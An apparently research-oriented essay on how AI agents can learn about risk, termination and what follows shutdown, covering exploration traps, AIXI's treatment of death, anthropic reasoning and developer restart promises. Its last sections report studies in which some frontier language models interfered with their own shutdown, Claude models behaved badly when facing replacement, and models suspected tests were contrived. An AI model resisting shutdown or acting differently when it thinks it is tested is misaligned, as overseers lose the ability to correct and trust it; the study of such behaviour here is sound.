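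An agent's attitude to ambiguity affects how much it learns before it settles on a choice. Suppose a third of the balls in an urn are black, and the rest are yellow or green in unknown proportions. In each round the agent bets on black or yellow and learns only whether it won. It thinks the share of yellow balls is equally likely to be zero, one third or two thirds, so at first each bet has a one in three chance of winning. An agent with no ambiguity aversion that gives any weight to the future starts with yellow, because it can switch to black if the bet goes badly. A strongly averse agent always bets on black and learns nothing about yellow. An agent with mild aversion and moderate patience tries yellow once and returns to black for good if it loses, which happens a third of the time when two thirds of the balls are yellow.

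Battigalli and colleagues prove that an ambiguity-averse agent would stop experimenting whenever an agent with the same beliefs but no ambiguity aversion would. If only one action has unknown odds, the averse agent also settles on an action at least as quickly and is no more likely to end up with the best one. In that case, aversion changes the agent's chance of getting stuck in a bad equilibrium but not which actions can be equilibria.

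Ambiguity aversion can help an agent learn when it has several uncertain actions. Suppose an aggressive bet pays 9 on average in a good world and 1 in a bad one, a cautious bet pays 5 in the good world and 4 in the bad one, and not betting pays 4.2. The world is good, but the agent initially gives this only a 50 per cent chance. If it has no ambiguity aversion and considers only the present round, it bets aggressively. One time in ten that bet pays nothing, and the agent then stops betting and never learns the truth. A moderately averse agent makes the cautious bet and receives 5, which proves that the world is good, so it bets aggressively from then on. The paper suggests that it is unusual for the less ambiguous action to be the more informative one.

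### One trial under a belief set

All these agents have complete preferences because the formula gives every action a number. An ambiguity-averse agent that keeps to a familiar action therefore rates it at least as highly as the alternatives. An agent that follows Bewley's rule, however, may have no preference about whether to experiment.

Suppose a known action pays 0.5 in every period. An untried action pays either 0.3 or 0.7 on average, and one trial reveals which. If $p$ is the probability of 0.7, the trial pays $0.3 + 0.4p$ on average, which is $0.2 - 0.4p$ less than the known action. In return, the agent has a probability $p$ of gaining 0.2 in every later period. The value of trying once, minus the value of never trying, is

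$$-0.2 + 0.4p + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,0.2p,$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

For an agent that cares only about the present, the threshold is 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9 it is 1/11, and with 0.99 it is 1/101.

Patience can therefore close a preference gap. An agent whose values of $p$ range from 0.2 to 0.8 cannot rank the two actions for a single period, because the range includes 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, a trial is worthwhile under every prior in its belief set, so the agent prefers to experiment and soon learns which action is better.

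Now suppose the belief set runs from $p = 0$ to $p = 0.8$. Under the prior that is certain of 0.3, the trial loses 0.2 and gains nothing later, whatever the discount factor, but it is worthwhile under the prior at $p = 0.8$. The agent therefore has a gap about experimenting at every discount factor below 1. The gap passes the small-improvement test because a one-off bonus of 0.1 for trying leaves it in place. A bonus of more than 0.2 would close it.

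Bewley's own model excludes a prior that is certain of 0.3, because every distribution in it gives some probability to every possible event. The gap remains without such a prior if the set includes every $p$ above zero, since some of these values fall below the threshold at any discount factor. But if the lowest value is 0.01, an agent with a discount factor above about 0.99 prefers to try. Whether patience can close the gap therefore depends on how close the priors in the set come to certainty, and experience with the known action cannot help the agent decide how close they should come.

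Bewley's inertia assumption makes the gap permanent. The agent does not prefer the trial, so it stays with the known action. That action's payoff of 0.5 leaves every prior unchanged, as the patient's years on the standard treatment did, so the agent faces the same choice in every later period.

A worst-case agent with the same belief set would also keep to the known action. But if the trial is the default, the worst-case agent cancels it because it prefers the known action, while the agent with a gap goes ahead because it has no preferred alternative. One trial is enough for it to learn which action is better, so whether the agent with a gap ever learns depends on its default.

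Somebody can also force the agent to try the action once, or the agent can explore at random. If it tries the action with probability 0.01 in each period, the chance that it hasn't done so after 500 periods is $0.99^{500}$, or less than 1 per cent. Tossing a coin whenever it has a gap would be faster, with only about one chance in a thousand of going ten periods without a trial. If the trial reveals 0.7, Bayes' rule cannot update a prior that was certain of 0.3, so the agent has to discard that prior. The new action is then better under all the remaining priors, whereas a result of 0.3 would leave only priors under which the old action is better.

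### Actions that cannot be undone

A trial is valuable because the agent can go back to the known action. Suppose instead that an agent that takes the untried action must keep taking it forever. The untried action is then better than the known one only if $p$ is above 1/2, whatever the discount factor. The patient agent whose range was 0.2 to 0.8 now has a gap, although it preferred to experiment when it could change its mind. Taking the action would still reveal its reward, but too late for the agent to use the information. Termination is a more extreme case, because the agent does not see the result.

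Random exploration closed the gap above because it eventually tries every action, which also makes it dangerous here. If a fatal action is always available and the agent tries it with probability 0.01 in each period, its chance of dying within 500 periods is over 99 per cent.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that more intelligent exploration can have a similar result. Much of the theory of trial-and-error learning, including Orseau and Armstrong's proof about interruptions, assumes that an agent can get from any situation to any other. Without that assumption, there may be traps, which are situations with no way back.

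Their agents receive rewards between 0 and 1. Let $V^\pi_\nu(h)$ be the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$ after history $h$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^*_\nu(h)$ be the highest expected reward that any policy could achieve from that point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate,

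$$V^*_\nu(h) - V^\pi_\nu(h) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability one}$$

as the history gets longer. This sounds modest, since the agent only has to do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent in an inescapable trap meets the requirement, because no other policy would do any better there.

Even so, such an agent has to keep trying every course of action in every recurring situation. Suppose it has followed one course of action in a recurring situation exactly ten times and will never do so again. A second environment could match the real one until the eleventh attempt and then give the maximum reward for ever. The agent's experience is the same in both, so it never makes the eleventh attempt in the second environment either, and it always falls short of the best possible reward there. This contradicts asymptotic optimality. The argument assumes that no course of action in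 the real environment leads to near-maximal rewards for ever, since an agent that had found one could safely stop exploring.

It follows that, with probability one, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If a course of action has probability at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, and opportunities to take it keep recurring, the agent takes it again and again, and its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero. The agent can survive only if the opportunities run out. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that position "incapacitated", because a capable agent in the real world could normally find some way to destroy itself. They prove a slightly weaker version of the result for agents whose shortfall disappears only on average over time.

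The theorem applies to agents that must do well in every computable environment. One author wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he could never find out. An agent that dismisses such possibilities in advance can survive, but it gives up the guarantee of eventually doing as well as possible.

A Bayesian agent may choose to give up that guarantee. In another example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other has a prior probability of 1/2 of never giving a reward; otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second action is worth trying at the start. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103, and trying again is no longer worth the lost reward.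 The agent would then never find out if the action started giving rewards at step 101. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when the risk outweighs the likely gain.

One proposed agent, called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. A proof shows that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero. The mentor does not have to be an expert but must reliably avoid disaster. Because Mentee leaves exploration to the mentor, it gets no direct evidence about actions the mentor always avoids. If an agent with a belief set learned this way, it could keep its preference gaps about those actions indefinitely.

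## What survival can and cannot teach an agent about its own end

A planetary rover that has crossed loose sand every day without getting stuck has some evidence about how dangerous the sand is, but none about what would happen to its survey if it got stuck for good. Engineers might send another rover or drop the project. Surviving helps an agent estimate how likely termination is, but not what the world will be like afterwards. The agent may need to know both before it can rank a dangerous action against a safe one.

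### Probabilities that add up to less than one

Theorists use AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, to study termination. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and initially gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule and chooses actions to maximise its expected discounted reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it is a useful model of a learner that can master any computable environment.

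Some programs produce percepts for a while and then stop. No algorithm can pick out all such programs in advance, so AIXI has to include them. When a program may stop, the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts add up to less than one. Mathematicians call a defective distribution of this kind a semimeasure, and the shortfall is its semimeasure loss. In environment $\nu$, after history $h$ and action $a$, the loss is

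$$L_\nu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid h, a),$$

where the sum runs over the possible percepts $e$. If one percept has probability 0.6 and the only other has 0.3, the loss is 0.1.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets this loss as the probability that the agent dies at that step. AIXI's policy takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. If no percept arrives, the policy has no input, so the agent can never act again. This matches shutdown as defined here, leaving aside restarts.

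### The reward for being dead

A more familiar way to model termination is a death state, which an agent can never leave and where it gets the same percept and reward at every step. Martin and colleagues prove that semimeasure loss is equivalent to a death state with a reward of zero. Suppose the loss at the next step is $L$, and the agent's expected value is $W$ if it survives. With semimeasure loss, the futures in which it dies add nothing to the sum, so its value is $(1-L)W$. With a death state, its value is $(1-L)W + L \times 0$, which is the same.

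AIXI acts as if it will receive zero reward at every step after its death, although nobody wrote that number into its design and AIXI did not learn it. It has to estimate how likely death is, but the value of what follows is fixed from the start.

Valuing death at zero means that adding a constant to every reward can change an agent's choices. Normally the constant makes no difference, because every policy gains the same amount, but an agent that can die collects it only while alive. Suppose an agent can either carry on forever at 0.5 per step or take an action that kills it at once. If the discount weights add up to one, carrying on is worth 0.5 and dying is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, carrying on is worth −0.5 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to die.

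Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment exactly avoids any action that is certain to kill it, provided that some other action is worth more than zero. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever it can. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore reverse the agent's behavior, but multiplying the rewards by a positive number cannot, because their signs stay the same. A designer can prevent the reversal by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others.

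They tentatively suggest that designers could use the switch as a safety device. Once an agent with negative rewards became capable of destroying itself, it would have a reason to do so instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself.

### What each survival shows

AIXI doesn't know its environment and has to estimate the risk of dying from experience. For any risky environment $\mu$, there is a safe counterpart that produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never stops. Let $w_\mu$ and $w_{\text{safe}}$ be the weights that the agent gives to the two. Each time a percept arrives, Bayes' rule changes their ratio to

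$$\frac{w_\mu}{w_{\text{safe}}} \times (1 - L_\mu).$$

The ratio can therefore never rise, and it falls whenever the agent survives a step that would have been dangerous in $\mu$.

Suppose an agent starts by giving equal weight to two environments, one with no risk of termination and one with a 10 per cent risk at every step.

| Steps survived | Weight on the risky environment | Estimated risk at the next step | Chance of lasting this long if the risk is real |
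|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 3.7% | 59% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 1.1% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.05% | 0.5% |

After surviving fifty steps, the agent puts its chance of termination at the next step at one in two thousand, but if it is in the risky environment, the chance is still 10 per cent. Only termination could have raised the weight it gives to the risky environment, and the agent would not have survived to update its beliefs. Before the first step, it has a 95 per cent chance of surviving, which would lower that weight from 0.5 to 0.474, and a 5 per cent chance of being terminated, which would justify raising it to 1. The expected weight is therefore still 0.5, as Bayes' rule requires, but the agent can only ever hold the lower of the two beliefs.

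Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero, whether or not its environment is safe. With a constant risk of 10 per cent per step, hardly any agent survives long enough for this to matter. The proof requires the agent to start by giving some probability to a safe version of its environment, as AIXI does. An agent that considered only risks of 5 and 10 per cent would become confident that the risk was 5 per cent, because each step it survives is evidence for the safest environment it considers.

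Survival can also narrow a belief set, because an agent is more likely to keep receiving percepts in a safe environment than in a risky one. If its initial weight on the risky environment is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, twenty survivals narrow the range to between 0.01 and 0.52, and after sixty the highest value is below 0.02. The health register provided no comparable evidence about how people who never got treatment B would have fared on it, because their missing outcomes had no effect on what the register contained.

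### A danger the agent always avoids

This evidence comes only from risks the agent has run. In another example from Martin and colleagues, the agent can stay on a safe path or jump off a cliff, which is certain to kill it. AIXI never jumps. It loses no probability at any step on the path, so the environment where jumping is fatal and the one where it is harmless predict the same percepts, and the agent's weights on the two never change.

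Suppose staying on the path earns 0.5 per step, while jumping earns 0.8 per step forever if it is harmless and 0 if it is fatal. An agent that thinks these two outcomes are equally likely values jumping at 0.4 per step, so it stays on the path. After a million steps, it is sure that it will survive if it stays, but it still thinks a jump is as likely to be fatal as harmless.

The seller who gave up on the high price was in a similar position, except that another trial could have given her good or bad news, whereas a jump can give the agent only good news. An agent that takes risks and survives therefore becomes confident that it is safe, while a cautious agent remains unsure about the dangers it has avoided.

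### Whether survivors should discount their luck

An agent that always finds itself alive may seem to learn nothing from that fact. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) make this argument about humanity in *Anthropic Shadow*. They point out that people can't find a catastrophe in their past that would have prevented their own existence. They call this hidden region of possible histories the anthropic shadow, and argue that it makes estimates of catastrophic risk based on the historical record too low.

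In their simplest model, a supervolcano erupts during some period with probability $P$, and humanity survives an eruption with probability $Q$. Given that humanity has survived, the probability that there was an eruption is

$$\frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ}.$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $Q = 0.1$ this is 1/11, so the true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times the estimate from the survivors' history. As $Q$ approaches zero, that factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly have killed everyone. Semimeasure loss is such an event for AIXI, so by their argument twenty survivals should not have reassured it.

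Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that what someone should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could easily have had different evidence. He accepts the calculation behind the figure of 5.5. If people already know that $P$ is 0.5, they should expect survivors to find eruptions in only one period in eleven. But it does not follow that people who find eruptions in one period in eleven should conclude that $P$ is 0.5.

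Suppose people find two eruptions in the past 22 periods and know that $Q$, the chance of surviving an eruption, is 0.1. If $P$, the chance of an eruption in each period, is 1/11, humanity had about a 15 per cent chance of surviving all 22 periods. If $P$ is 1/2, it had about two chances in a million. Survival alone therefore favours the lower $P$ by about 79,000 to one. Among histories that humanity survives, exactly two eruptions would occur in 28 per cent of cases if $P$ is 1/2 but in only 1.9 per cent if $P$ is 1/11, which favours the higher $P$ by about 15 to one. Taken together, the evidence favours the lower $P$ by about 5,150 to one.

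A coin that landed heads twice in 22 tosses would give exactly the same odds. The probability of $k$ eruptions in $n$ periods, none of them fatal, is

$$\binom{n}{k} P^k (1-P)^{n-k} \times Q^k,$$

and the last factor does not contain $P$. Once people know how many eruptions there were, the fact that they survived them says nothing more about how often eruptions happen. Thomas thinks that believers in the shadow consider only what the record shows given survival, and forget what survival itself shows. *Against Anthropic Shadow* has a similar example about a planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. Observers who already have the historical record learn nothing more about the risk from the colour.

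Thomas adds a Martian called Jill to test whether it matters that the survivors could not have seen a fatal eruption. Jill watches the Earth from Mars, where she would survive to see one. If she sees the Earth survive for a very long time, she can infer that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, can know everything about its history that Jill knows. He also knows that he is Jack, but this is equally probable whatever the rate of eruptions, so he should draw the same conclusion.

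Counting agents supports Thomas's view. Suppose a thousand agents start in the safe environment and a thousand in the one with a 10 per cent risk per step. After twenty steps, all the safe agents and about 122 of the others are still running. The risky environment then contains 11 per cent of the survivors, which is the probability each survivor assigns to being in it. The 122 have reasoned correctly from what they know, even though they are badly wrong about their situation.

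Choosing agents to study because they had survived would introduce a bias. Thomas compares this with a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notices that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He would have found the same however unhealthy the diet was. If he had picked ten young people at random and they had all lived to a hundred, that would have been good evidence for the diet. An engineer who examines only the agents still running has the same kind of evidence as the man who seeks out centenarians, while an agent that started with a prior and has lived through the risk has the kind that the random sample would give.

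The dispute also affects estimates of humanity's risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) conclude in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that the natural risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 per year. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and at that rate it would have had less than one chance in a million of lasting so long. They worried that their estimate could be biased, since only a species with a long past can study its own record, and tried to correct for this. Thomas objects that the correction takes for granted that humans survived long enough to become observers, even though that survival is itself strong evidence of a low risk. Including that evidence in the calculation gives the original estimates again.

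Thomas's argument requires Jill to set her initial probability of an eruption equal to its chance, even though eruptions affect how many people will ever live. He expects this premise to be controversial. Someone might instead apply the chances to a person who does not yet know who they are. Learning their identity would then favour worlds with few people. For example, if they are unsure whether the world contains ten people or a hundred, finding out which person they are favours the smaller world by ten to one. Thomas thinks that ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on such a strange starting point. This seems right, but the foundations are still unsettled, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) is an attempt to derive the correct likelihood function for such problems. The dispute matters less for AIXI, which has its prior before its first percept and never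 has to work out which of several observers it is.

Even if Thomas is right, survival is evidence only about dangers like those already survived. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued in 1983 that particle colliders would not destroy the world, because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon at far higher energies for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reject this argument because nobody could have observed the disaster if it had happened. Thomas's reply removes that objection, but the argument still assumes that collisions in a laboratory are like those in nature. If they differ in some way that matters, past survival is not evidence that running a collider is safe.

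### Missing probability as ignorance

AIXI may learn from surviving how likely termination is, but it still values whatever comes afterwards at zero. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the probability missing from AIXI's predictions has to mean termination. A program that stops producing percepts may just have stopped making predictions, and they know of no strong argument that this tends to happen when an agent would die. On their alternative reading, the missing probability means that the agent does not know what will follow.

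They turn the semimeasure into a belief set, which contains every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. In effect, each distribution takes the probability lost after a given history and shares it out in some way among that history's possible continuations. To value a policy, they use the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities do not add up to one. For a total reward $f$ that is never negative, it is

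$$\oint f\, d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(f \ge b)\, db.$$

At each level $b$, $\nu(f \ge b)$ includes only the probability that is guaranteed to give a reward of at least $b$. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.6 to a total reward of 1 and probability 0.3 to a total reward of 0.5. The remaining 0.1 is missing and could give any reward from 0 to 1. Then $\nu(f \ge b)$ is 0.9 for levels up to 0.5 and 0.6 for levels from there up to 1, so the integral is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.75$. This is also the expected reward if the missing 0.1 gives no reward. In general, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected value under any distribution in the belief set.

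If rewards are never negative but can be zero, the worst continuation is a reward of zero forever, and the Choquet integral then gives exactly AIXI's usual value. An agent that expects to die will therefore behave identically to one that expects the worst, and nobody could tell from their choices which reading is correct.

The two readings differ once rewards can be negative. Suppose the agent that could carry on at 0.5 per step or take an action that ended its percepts originally had rewards from 0 to 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes carrying on worth −0.5 per step. If the agent treats the missing probability as death, the action is still worth 0, so it chooses to die. But an agent that treats the missing probability as ignorance values the action by its worst case, which is now −1 at every step, so it carries on as before. Its ranking stays the same because the worst case shifts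 with the rewards.

This work is at an early stage. Wyeth's summary, *AIXI with general utility functions*, describes it as a conference paper without complete proofs and says any application to safety would come much later. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for example, still uses the older interpretation, treating a semimeasure's lost probability as the chance that the sequence ends at that point.

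### A risky policy with an unknown remainder

Wyeth and Hutter also acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. An agent could instead keep its whole belief set and follow Bewley's rule, which would leave it with a preference gap whenever the distributions disagree.

Their example of a "perilous" environment can show when this happens. At each step, the agent chooses action 1 for a reward of 1 or action 2 for a reward of 2. Action 2 has a 50 per cent chance of ending the agent's percepts before it receives the reward. The reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$, so these weights add up to one. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 has a probability of $2^{-t}$ of receiving its reward at step $t$, so the policy is worth

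$$2\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

On the usual reading, the safe policy is better.

Now suppose that the lost probability carries an unknown reward of $c$ per step, starting at the step where the percepts would have stopped. They stop at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, and the steps from then on have a total weight of $2^{-(t-1)}$. This adds

$$c\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 2^{-(t-1)} = \frac{2}{3}c$$

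to the value of the risky policy, which becomes $\frac{2}{3}(1 + c)$. The risky policy is better if $c$ is above 0.5 and worse if it is below.

| What the agent assumes about the lost probability | Value of the risky policy | Ranking against the safe policy, worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| It brings nothing | 2/3 | prefers the safe policy |
| It brings between 1 and 2 per step | 4/3 to 2 | prefers the risky policy |
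| It brings between 0 and 2 per step | 2/3 to 2 | preference gap |

The middle row applies if the agent considers only the rewards in the original example, where the lowest is 1. In that case, even an agent that assumes the worst prefers the risky policy. The gap appears only if the missing part could be worse than anything the agent can receive while it is running. The gap passes the small-improvement test because raising the reward for action 1 from 1 to 1.1 leaves the safe policy well inside the range.

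Survival can close this gap even though the agent learns nothing about $c$. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.9 to the perilous environment and 0.1 to its safe counterpart, where action 2 always pays 2. The risky policy is worth at least $0.9 \times \frac{2}{3} + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.8$ and at most 2, so the agent has a preference gap. If its default is action 2, each survival halves the odds that the environment is perilous. After two survivals, the weight on the perilous environment is about 0.69, and the risky policy is worth at least 1.08. The agent now prefers the risky policy whatever $c$ is, because too little of its future depends on $c$ to change that preference.

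By contrast, an action that is certain to end the agent's percepts at once has value $c$, which lies between 0 and 2, while continuing with action 1 is worth 1. As long as the agent keeps running, its percepts are equally probable whatever $c$ is, so surviving longer does not narrow the range. The agent can take the action and see what happens next if the missing probability was only a failure of prediction, but if it was a real shutdown and $c$ measures how well things go in the world afterwards, the agent will receive no percept from which to learn $c$.

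## What others can tell an agent about events after its shutdown

An agent cannot learn how well things go after its shutdown if it would receive the same percepts whatever happened later. Many later events, however, are related to things it can observe before shutdown. A woman who makes a will won't see her executor share out the estate, but she can learn about the executor's likely conduct by finding out how executors have handled other estates and what the law requires of them.

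Other estates are evidence for the woman because she believes that whatever keeps most executors honest also applies to hers. If she thought her executor had nothing in common with the others, ten thousand well-run estates would not change her opinion of him. An agent can therefore learn about an event it won't witness only if it assumes a link between that event and what it does observe. This assumption is part of the agent's prior, and data cannot revise it for the agent's own case.

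### Where the evidence can come from

Suppose a company runs many copies of the same agent and shuts some of them down. A copy that is still running can read records of what happened to the others. To apply those records to itself, it has to assume that its own shutdown will be like theirs. This assumption is reasonable if the company shuts copies down on a rotating schedule, but much less so if it shut the others down for maintenance and is shutting this one down because it misbehaved.

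A restarted instance can read logs of what happened while it was off, but it has to trust that they are complete and unaltered. Even perfect logs cover only the shutdowns that ended in a restart. If the company restarts instances after 90 per cent of shutdowns, and the logs show that work went well during 80 per cent of those absences, then it went well after somewhere between 72 and 82 per cent of all shutdowns. An instance that faces permanent shutdown needs the rate for the 10 per cent that didn't end in a restart, which these logs don't contain. An instance's own restarts are also one-sided evidence, as its survival was, because it can never discover that nobody restarted it.

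Someone may tell the agent what will happen, but this is evidence only if the speaker would be less likely to say it if it were false. Suppose the agent puts the chance of a restart between one third and two thirds, and its developer then promises one. If developers who intend a restart make this promise 95 per cent of the time, and other developers make it 60 per cent of the time, the promise multiplies the odds by about 1.6, and the range moves to between 44 and 76 per cent. If both kinds of developer always promise a restart, the range doesn't change. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs other evidence about how often developers make false promises.

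An agent can also predict later events from its knowledge of how the world works. If it has watched a backup system copy the company's files every night for a year, it can expect the system to copy them tonight, after the shutdown. *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich, 2025) uses David Lewis's distinction between sensitive and insensitive causal relations. A causal relation is insensitive if it would hold in many different circumstances, as a switch lights a lamp whatever the weather, and sensitive if small changes would break it. The agent's prediction assumes that the backups are insensitive to its own absence. If the agent has been repairing the system after every crash, the year of successful backups is misleading evidence of what will happen without it.

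An agent can check such assumptions on other cases, for instance by seeing whether the first thirty records predicted the next twenty, but not on its own final shutdown, because that comes after its last check.

### Forty-five restarts in fifty

The statistician Peter Walley devised a model of how much someone who starts with no opinion can learn from a record. Walley's *Inferences from Multinomial Data* applies it to predicting the colour of the next marble drawn from a bag whose contents are completely unknown. When only two results are possible, statisticians call it the imprecise beta model.

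The model's belief set contains many priors, each of which acts like $s$ imaginary earlier cases, a share $t$ of them successes. After $n$ successes in $N$ real cases, such a prior gives the next case a probability of success of

$$\frac{n + st}{N + s}.$$

The set includes every $t$ between 0 and 1, so the probability ranges from $n/(N+s)$ to $(n+s)/(N+s)$. Walley's model uses a fixed $s$, and the agent learns more slowly when $s$ is larger.

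If $s$ is 2 and the company has restarted 45 of the 50 instances it has shut down, the chance that it will restart the next one is between 45/52 (0.865) and 47/52 (0.904).

This calculation treats all the cases as independent draws from one population, and the agent may doubt that its own shutdown belongs to that population. Suppose it allows a probability of up to $\varepsilon$ that its case is unlike the record, and in that event a restart could have any probability at all. The range becomes

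$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{n}{N+s} \quad\text{to}\quad (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{n+s}{N+s} + \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 20 per cent, the range after 50 records is 0.69 to 0.92.

| Instances shut down | Restarted | Chance of restart if the next case is like the record | Chance if up to 20% of cases may be unlike it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.75 to 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.93 |
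| 50 | 45 | 0.865 to 0.904 | 0.69 to 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.898 to 0.900 | 0.72 to 0.92 |

With more records, the first range shrinks almost to a point, but the second always stays at least 0.2 wide. Whether that matters depends on what the agent can get by not shutting down. Suppose it values a restart at 1 and no restart at 0, and not shutting down is worth a sure 0.7. With the second range, the agent has a preference gap after 50 records. After a thousand, it has no gap, because even the lowest value of shutting down is above 0.7. If the sure alternative is worth 0.85, the gap remains no matter how many records arrive, whereas an agent without the 20 per cent doubt would have preferred the shutdown after 50. The records give neither agent any evidence about how large the doubt should be.

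Walley's model also assumes that the agent knows for certain what happened to each instance. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, prove that if every report could be wrong, however rarely, the range stays at 0 to 1 after any number of reports. The belief set includes priors that put almost all their probability on the company never restarting anything. Whether the agent has 45 reported restarts or many more, the set contains a prior under which they are probably all mistakes. The lower end rises above zero only if the agent has at least one report that only a real restart could have produced.

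Piatti and colleagues think this raises a serious question about using the model in practice. The problem seems to lie more with the model than with learning from other people's reports. In one of their examples, an observer has 35 reports, each with a one in five chance of being wrong, and the forecast rises to 1 only for priors with $t$ above about 0.99999. An agent can learn from fallible reports if it knows how often they are wrong and leaves out all priors within some fixed distance of certainty, but it can't use the reports to choose that distance.

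### Rewards for what happens afterwards

Designers can make an agent respond to post-shutdown outcomes without showing it any of them. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts an agent's behaviour over many episodes so that the agent earns more reward. By convention, programmers give the state in which an episode ends a future value of zero. The agent does not learn this value from experience, just as AIXI does not learn that its death is worth nothing. At the last step, Q-learning, the method the warehouse robot uses, therefore moves its estimate towards the immediate reward alone. When an episode stops only because its time ran out, programmers often replace the zero with an estimate of what the agent would have gone on to earn.

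Designers can also wait to see what happens after an episode and add a score for it to the final reward. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing its task. It can then stop at once or first write notes for its successor, which reduces its reward by 0.1 but raises the successor's chance of success from 40 to 90 per cent. If the designers don't score later events, the agent receives 1 for stopping at once and 0.9 for writing notes. If they add 1 whenever the successor succeeds, the average rewards become 1.4 and 1.8, so training will favour writing notes.

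The agent never sees a successor at work, but the designers do. If the agent writes notes in a random selection of its early episodes, the designers' scores amount to a randomised experiment on what notes achieve. This works only for outcomes that somebody can observe and score before training finishes. The habit of writing notes will be useful at a real shutdown only if that shutdown is like the ones in training. The agent need not believe anything about successors, since it may write notes just because doing so earned reward.

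### Telling models what will follow

Developers can also tell a language model what will follow its shutdown and see whether its behaviour changes. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that some leading models sometimes interfere with their own shutdown to finish a task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then investigated the causes. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that clearer instructions removed the resistance in three leading models. So did giving the models a reason for the shutdown, which was that they would be wiped and a more capable system would replace them. He concludes that the earlier results are not strong evidence of resistance when both the request and the reasons for it are clear.

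In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the models received the news about their replacement on top of clearer instructions. Those instructions had already raised compliance to 100 per cent, so the news could not raise it further. The result therefore does not show that models accept shutdown once they know what will follow. The news did not lower compliance either, but an explicit order to put shutdown first could have hidden a weaker effect in that direction.

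The models may not have believed the news. The team thinks it quite plausible that the models recognised a contrived test that posed no real threat to them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often speculated in its reasoning that the setup might be a trick. A model would also comply if it believed the news but did not care about being replaced, or if it cared but put its instructions first. One reader who replied to the report favours an explanation similar to the last one, in which the models see the advantage of staying on but give more weight to explicit orders.

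To isolate the effect of a model's beliefs about events after its shutdown, researchers would have to keep the instructions fixed and vary only what they tell the model about those events. They would need to start from a level of compliance that could rise or fall, and to check separately whether the model believed them.

### A developer's promises

Models can also learn about shutdown from developers' public statements. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company. The promise lasts for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also promises to interview models when it retires them and to record their preferences, but it does not commit to acting on those preferences.

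A model that believes this learns that somebody will be able to run it again, at least while the company lasts, but not whether anybody will or what else will happen in the meantime.

A careful model would also consider why the company made the promise. Anthropic says that in tests, some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. It says it wants to handle retirement in ways that models will find less concerning. A developer with that aim has a reason to reassure models whether or not it will keep its word, so its promises are weaker evidence. Making them in public helps, because outsiders may notice if the company breaks them.

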